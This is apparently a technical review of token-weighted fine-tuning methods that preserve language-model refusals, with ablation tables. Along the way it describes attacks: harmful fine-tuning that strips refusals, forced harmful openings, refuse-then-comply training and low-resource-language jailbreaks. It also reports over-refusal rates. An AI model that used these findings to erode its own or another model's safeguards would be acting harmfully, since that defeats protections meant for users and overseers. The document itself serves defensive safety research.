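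Comparing DOOR with W-DOOR may not completely isolate the effect of the token weights, because the published formulas also differ in another way. DOOR applies the term that suppresses harmful answers to the whole response, while W-DOOR applies it token by token.

Zhao and colleagues also found that robustness depended little on the exact weights. It stayed about the same when they changed τ, replaced the formula with one that levels off, and used a model without safeguards as the reference. They attribute the gain partly to lower weights on incidental words in the refusal. Harmful answers contain many of the same words, so making those words more likely would interfere with suppressing the answers.

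The weights emphasize words such as "cannot" mainly when a harmful opening precedes the refusal. Without one, most of the weight falls on words that have little to do with refusing. This makes sense if both models already refuse from the start, because the ratio at the decision token is then close to 1.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, base their weights on how certain two copies of the same model are. The "student" receives a harmful request in a language such as Javanese, in which the model's safeguards are weak. The "teacher" also receives it in English, with an instruction to reason in English first. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence at each token, which gets the weight

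$$w_t=\left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1-p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, $y_t^*$ is the teacher's most probable token, and $p_S$ is the student's probability for that token. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

The weight is high where the teacher is certain and the student disagrees. If the teacher gives "cannot" nearly all the probability, the weight before rescaling is about 0.95 when the student gives the word a probability of 0.05, and about 0.05 when the student gives it 0.95. The disagreement part of the weight is 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the token. This also measures the size of an ordinary gradient, so the method mostly amplifies tokens that already have a strong effect on training.

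On average, safety-critical tokens received only modestly more weight than other tokens. GPT-4o sorted the tokens into these two groups, and the mean weights were 0.189 for critical tokens and 0.112 for the rest in Qwen3-8B, and 0.182 and 0.117 in Llama-3-8B. A few tokens could still have had much larger weights.

Qin and colleagues compared weighted and uniform training on four models and two benchmarks, with responses sampled from either the teacher or the student. Weighting lowered the attack success rate in all 16 comparisons. With student-sampled responses, Llama-3-8B's average rate across ten languages on one benchmark fell from 21.2% to 3.3% with uniform training and to 2.0% with weighted training. Llama-2-7B's rate fell from 5.0% to 2.5%, and Qwen3-8B's only from 11.1% to 10.0%.

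These rates count invalid responses as successful attacks. After one version of the weighted training, Qwen3-8B's rate in Swahili was still 63.8%, and invalid text accounted for 57.1 of those percentage points. Part of the benefit may therefore be more coherent writing, at least for that model. Still, the gain was consistent across 16 comparisons, so the weights probably help a little.

### Preserving a refusal during other training

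Qi and colleagues designed a loss whose weights fall as the model moves away from its starting point. Let $\Delta_t$ be the log of the reference token's original probability divided by its current probability. The loss at position t is

$$\ell_t=\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

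At the start of training, $\Delta_t$ is 0 and the weight is 1, as in standard fine-tuning. If the token's probability has since grown by a factor of $r$, the weight is $2/(1+r^{\beta_t})$. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight fall faster as $r$ grows.

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the weight on a reference token that starts with a probability of 0.05, such as the opening of an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

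| Current probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.006 |

By the time the token's probability reaches 0.50, a β of 2 has removed almost all of its training signal. The constraint hardly affects tokens that the model already predicted well. A token that starts at 0.50 can at most double in probability, so its weight never falls below 0.40.

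The weight is always positive, so it slows a change but never reverses it. If the first few updates are too large, they can remove the refusal before the weights fall. The researchers therefore combined the constraint with the ten-update warmup described earlier. Their ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat separates the effects of the constraint and the warmup. The figures are harmfulness rates, and the first two columns repeat the earlier results.

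| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| "Absolutely obedient" assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The main results compare the first and last columns, which overstates the constraint's effect in some rows. With harmful answers, warmup alone did nothing, so the fall from 88.9% to 4.6% depends on the constraint. With Samsum, the constraint alone only lowered the rate from 23.4% to 23.1%, so almost all of the fall to 3.2% came from warmup.

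The constraint also made some tasks harder to learn. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8k was 41.7% after standard fine-tuning and 37.4% with warmup and the constraint. Warmup alone gave 41.6%, so the drop came from the constraint. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT had no such drop, scoring 63.3% after standard fine-tuning and 63.6% after constrained fine-tuning.

To check whether the position of the constraint matters, Qi and colleagues also used the same β for every token. With β = 0.1 throughout, harmful fine-tuning still brought the harmfulness rate to 86.2%, so nearly all the protection comes from raising β for only the first five tokens. With β = 2 throughout, the rate was 0.5%, but GSM8k accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before training. A strong constraint on the whole answer protects refusals by preventing the model from learning the task.

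Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, they fine-tuned models on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. With GSM8k as the task, the constraint lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench only from 87.0% to 78.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the rate from 94.5% to 80.0%, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 56.0%, slightly below the original model's. It worked better on Gemma-2-9B, lowering the rate from 86.0% to 42.5% with no loss of accuracy.

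Training length may explain some of the difference. Qi and colleagues made at most about 50 updates on the harmful answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained for three passes with two examples per batch, which comes to 7,500 updates if each batch produced one. A constraint that only slows change gives less protection the longer training lasts. The models, data and training method also differed, which could also explain the results.

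### Holding refusal words in place

Bach and Tran keep the usual loss, without reducing the weight on the reference tokens, and add a penalty that keeps the logits of refusal words such as "I" and "cannot" close to their original values. The penalty, called safety token regularization, is the squared difference between the current and original logits, multiplied by a factor λ that sets its strength. It can therefore pull a logit back after it has moved.

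Standard fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples made Llama-2-7B-Chat give harmful responses to 62.3% of test requests. Penalizing changes to "I" alone during fine-tuning kept the rate at 0%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate was 12.7% before fine-tuning and 47.3% after standard fine-tuning. With the penalty, it was 13.5% for "I" alone, 7.7% for "cannot" alone and 4.0% for both.

The success is a little surprising, because a token's probability can change while its logit stays fixed. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Here" 0.05. Raising the logit of "Here" by 5.9 swaps the two probabilities without changing the logit of "I", so the penalty would be zero even though the model now complies.

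Bach and Tran also found that penalizing changes to random tokens made the model safer. So some of the protection may come from keeping the model close to its original state in general, rather than from preserving the words of a refusal.

Wang, Shi and colleagues choose the words from data. They take refusals written by a safety-trained model and run both that model and its base model over them. For each token, they average the difference between the two models' probabilities across positions. The 50 tokens with the largest average increases form the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also a comma, "or" and "can".

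They tested the list on the base model by adding 5 to the logits of all 50 tokens at every step. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost for random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the share only to 41.5%. The researchers conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens, but most responses that had been safe remained safe without any of them, which suggests a weaker dependence.

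Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty over the listed tokens and weights those with larger increases more heavily. It also corrects a problem caused by teacher forcing. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the original model is given the beginning of that answer and may no longer favour a refusal, so its predictions are a poor target for the fine-tuned model. PACT therefore mixes in predictions the original model makes without the prompt, mainly over the early part of the response.

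The ablation adds these parts one at a time. It uses Qwen2.5-7B, a news classification task and 10% harmful data.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Attack success on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the listed tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Listed tokens, weighted by importance | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Predictions without the prompt mixed in | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Less mixing at later positions | 89.1% | 13.5% |

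Restricting the penalty to the list improved safety by only 4 percentage points, and importance weights added 17.5. The largest improvement, 41 points, came from changing the predictions that the penalty is meant to preserve. Focusing on the right tokens helps, but much less if the target predictions at those tokens no longer favour refusing.

### Weighting by current probability

Some general-purpose methods weight tokens to improve performance in mathematics or coding, without trying to identify refusals. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One of these, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently assigns to the reference token. The reasoning is that forcing a model to predict very unlikely tokens may damage what it has already learned.

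DFT reduces the weight of an improbable decision token. At a probability of 0.05, the token gets one twentieth of its normal weight, and its gradient shrinks from 0.95 to 0.0475. A content token with a probability of 0.95 has a gradient of 0.05, which DFT multiplies by 0.95, so its gradient is also 0.0475. In the earlier example with 299 such content tokens, whose gradients point in unrelated directions, the decision token's share of the gradient's squared length falls from 55% to 0.3%.

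DFT protects an existing refusal when the training data contains a few harmful answers. The model gives "Here" a low probability after a harmful request, so DFT gives that token a low weight, which stops it from dominating the update. Suppose the model chooses between only two openings and training uses small steps of plain gradient descent. The probability of complying then takes 6.4 times as many steps to rise from 0.05 to 0.50 with DFT as with standard fine-tuning, and about 128 times as many to rise from 0.001 to 0.50.

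The protection weakens as training proceeds because the weight grows with the probability. *PriFT* avoids this by taking each weight from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. In the same two-token example, a starting probability of 0.05 would then slow the change by a factor of 20 throughout training.

The same arithmetic applies to teaching a new refusal. If a model complies with a dangerous request 95% of the time and the new reference response refuses, the refusal's decision token has a low probability. Both kinds of weighting would then slow learning to refuse as much as they slowed the damage. They would also preserve unwanted refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill a computer process.

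A developer could use probability weighting for ordinary task data and keep full weight on examples meant to change a decision. Methods with a minimum weight, such as TALR, would still let improbable tokens contribute to training. ProFit is riskier for teaching refusals because it gives no weight to tokens below a chosen probability.

The experiments in *PriFT* cover only mathematics, code and medicine, so the method's effect on refusals is inferred from its formula. They do show that weighting tokens by probability can keep a model from learning improbable ones. After training with DFT on medical questions, the tokens that were initially least probable moved towards a probability of zero, while those that were initially most probable became nearly certain.

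In another test, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained on only half of the response tokens. Training on the half with the highest current probabilities gave a medical accuracy of 27.3%, below the untrained model's 31.4%, while training on the least probable half gave 33.8%. Probability weighting apparently discounts the tokens the model still had to learn.

### Over-refusal and word lists

Extra weight on refusing could teach a model to refuse harmless requests too. Zhao and colleagues report that refusals on XSTest questions rose from 40.7% with DOOR to 44.0% with W-DOOR. They suggest that some training examples cut off a harmful answer before anything harmful appears, so the model learns to refuse after harmless text.

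The size of the increase is hard to judge. The paper describes 350 safe questions, but no whole number out of 350 rounds to 40.7%. That rate does match 183 out of 450, and the full benchmark has 450 questions, 200 of them unsafe. If the rates cover the full set, some of the additional refusals may have been correct. The paper also gives the same two rates for Llama and Gemma, which may be a copying error.

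Over-refusal need not get worse with more training. As Gemma was trained longer with W-DOOR, it refused fewer XSTest questions, and forced openings also succeeded less often. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous should help, because it adds decision tokens for complying to the data. If the developer gives extra weight only to refusals, the imbalance between refusing and complying gets worse.

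Penalties that preserve the original predictions should carry less risk, since they train the model to behave as it did before. But PACT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0%, so it apparently did more than preserve refusals. Accuracy on GSM8k stayed high, but mathematics questions do not test how the model treats borderline requests.

Another objection is that fixed word lists miss some refusals and include words that also occur in compliant answers. The same problem arises when researchers use these lists to identify decision tokens. A list in one language may also offer little protection in others.

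An incomplete list matters less for a training penalty than for a detector, because training changes shared parameters, so the penalty may still preserve refusals that use words not on the list. The results with random tokens support this. W-DOOR and Qin and colleagues' method avoid the problem by calculating weights from differences between models' predictions. This also allowed Qin and colleagues' method to work in languages absent from its training data.

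### Recovery examples and shallow safety alignment

If safety training already acts mainly on the opening, giving the opening more weight could make the problem worse. The constrained loss protects the first five tokens but doesn't help the model stop once it has begun a harmful answer. An attack that trains the model to open with a refusal and then comply, as Kazdan and colleagues' does, would leave those tokens largely unchanged.

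To address the problem, Qi and colleagues used the extra training described earlier, in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. One recovery example includes the text "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request." The original model would almost never refuse at that point, so the refusal's first tokens have large gradients even without extra weight.

Each batch had 16 safety examples and, to keep the model useful, 64 ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers. The refusal loss had a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary loss 0.8. This extra training made Llama-2-7B-Chat much harder to attack.

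| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced 5-token harmful opening | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced 10-token opening | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced 20-token opening | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced 40-token opening | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst response across many sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The protection extended well beyond the opening. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

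Recovery training also made later fine-tuning safer. After standard training on Samsum, the harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. Recovery training helped much less when the model was fine-tuned on harmful answers, as described earlier. Adding the constrained loss and warmup in that case lowered the rate from 55.2% to 5.2%, which was no better than the 4.6% achieved by using them on the original model.

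Giving decision tokens more weight makes safety alignment shallower if every refusal in the training data starts at the first token, but it doesn't have to with other data. The examples determine where in a response the model learns to refuse, and the weights affect how strongly it learns to refuse there. W-DOOR combines token weights with recovery examples, and models trained with it differ from the original model more evenly across token positions in their predictions than models trained with DPO do.

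### Losses with different weights are not comparable scores

Changing the token weights changes the reported loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose the decision token of a 300-token refusal has a loss of 3.0 nats and each of the 299 content tokens has a loss of 1.0. The ordinary average is 1.007. If the decision token gets a weight of 100 and the others get 1, the weighted average is 1.50. If each token's weight is its probability, as in DFT, and the total is divided by 300, the result is 0.37.

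Probability weighting also means that a lower loss no longer always indicates a better prediction. A correct token with probability p contributes −p log p, which is 0.049 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.007 at 0.001, so the loss is lower when the model almost rules out the correct token than when it is nearly certain of it. DFT treats the weight as a constant when it calculates gradients, so training still raises the token's probability. But if the same formula is used as a validation score, the score could improve when a model stops refusing.

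The constrained loss is on yet another scale. Before training, every $\Delta_t$ is zero and each token contributes $(2/\beta_t)\log 2$, which is 0.69 for β = 2 and 13.9 for β = 0.1. A 300-token response therefore starts at 13.65 nats per token, whatever the model or text. Methods that calculate weights from the current model, such as Qin and colleagues', change the weights during training, so even two checkpoints from the same run have different scoring rules.

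Developers can train with any weights, but they need to score every checkpoint with the same formula. Bach and Tran take a similar approach when they compare evaluation losses. Standard fine-tuning gave a loss of 0.79 and an attack success rate of 16.7%. Their penalty on "I" gave 0.80 and 2.9% with λ = 1, and 0.81 and 0.58% with λ = 2. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would therefore have chosen the least safe of the three.
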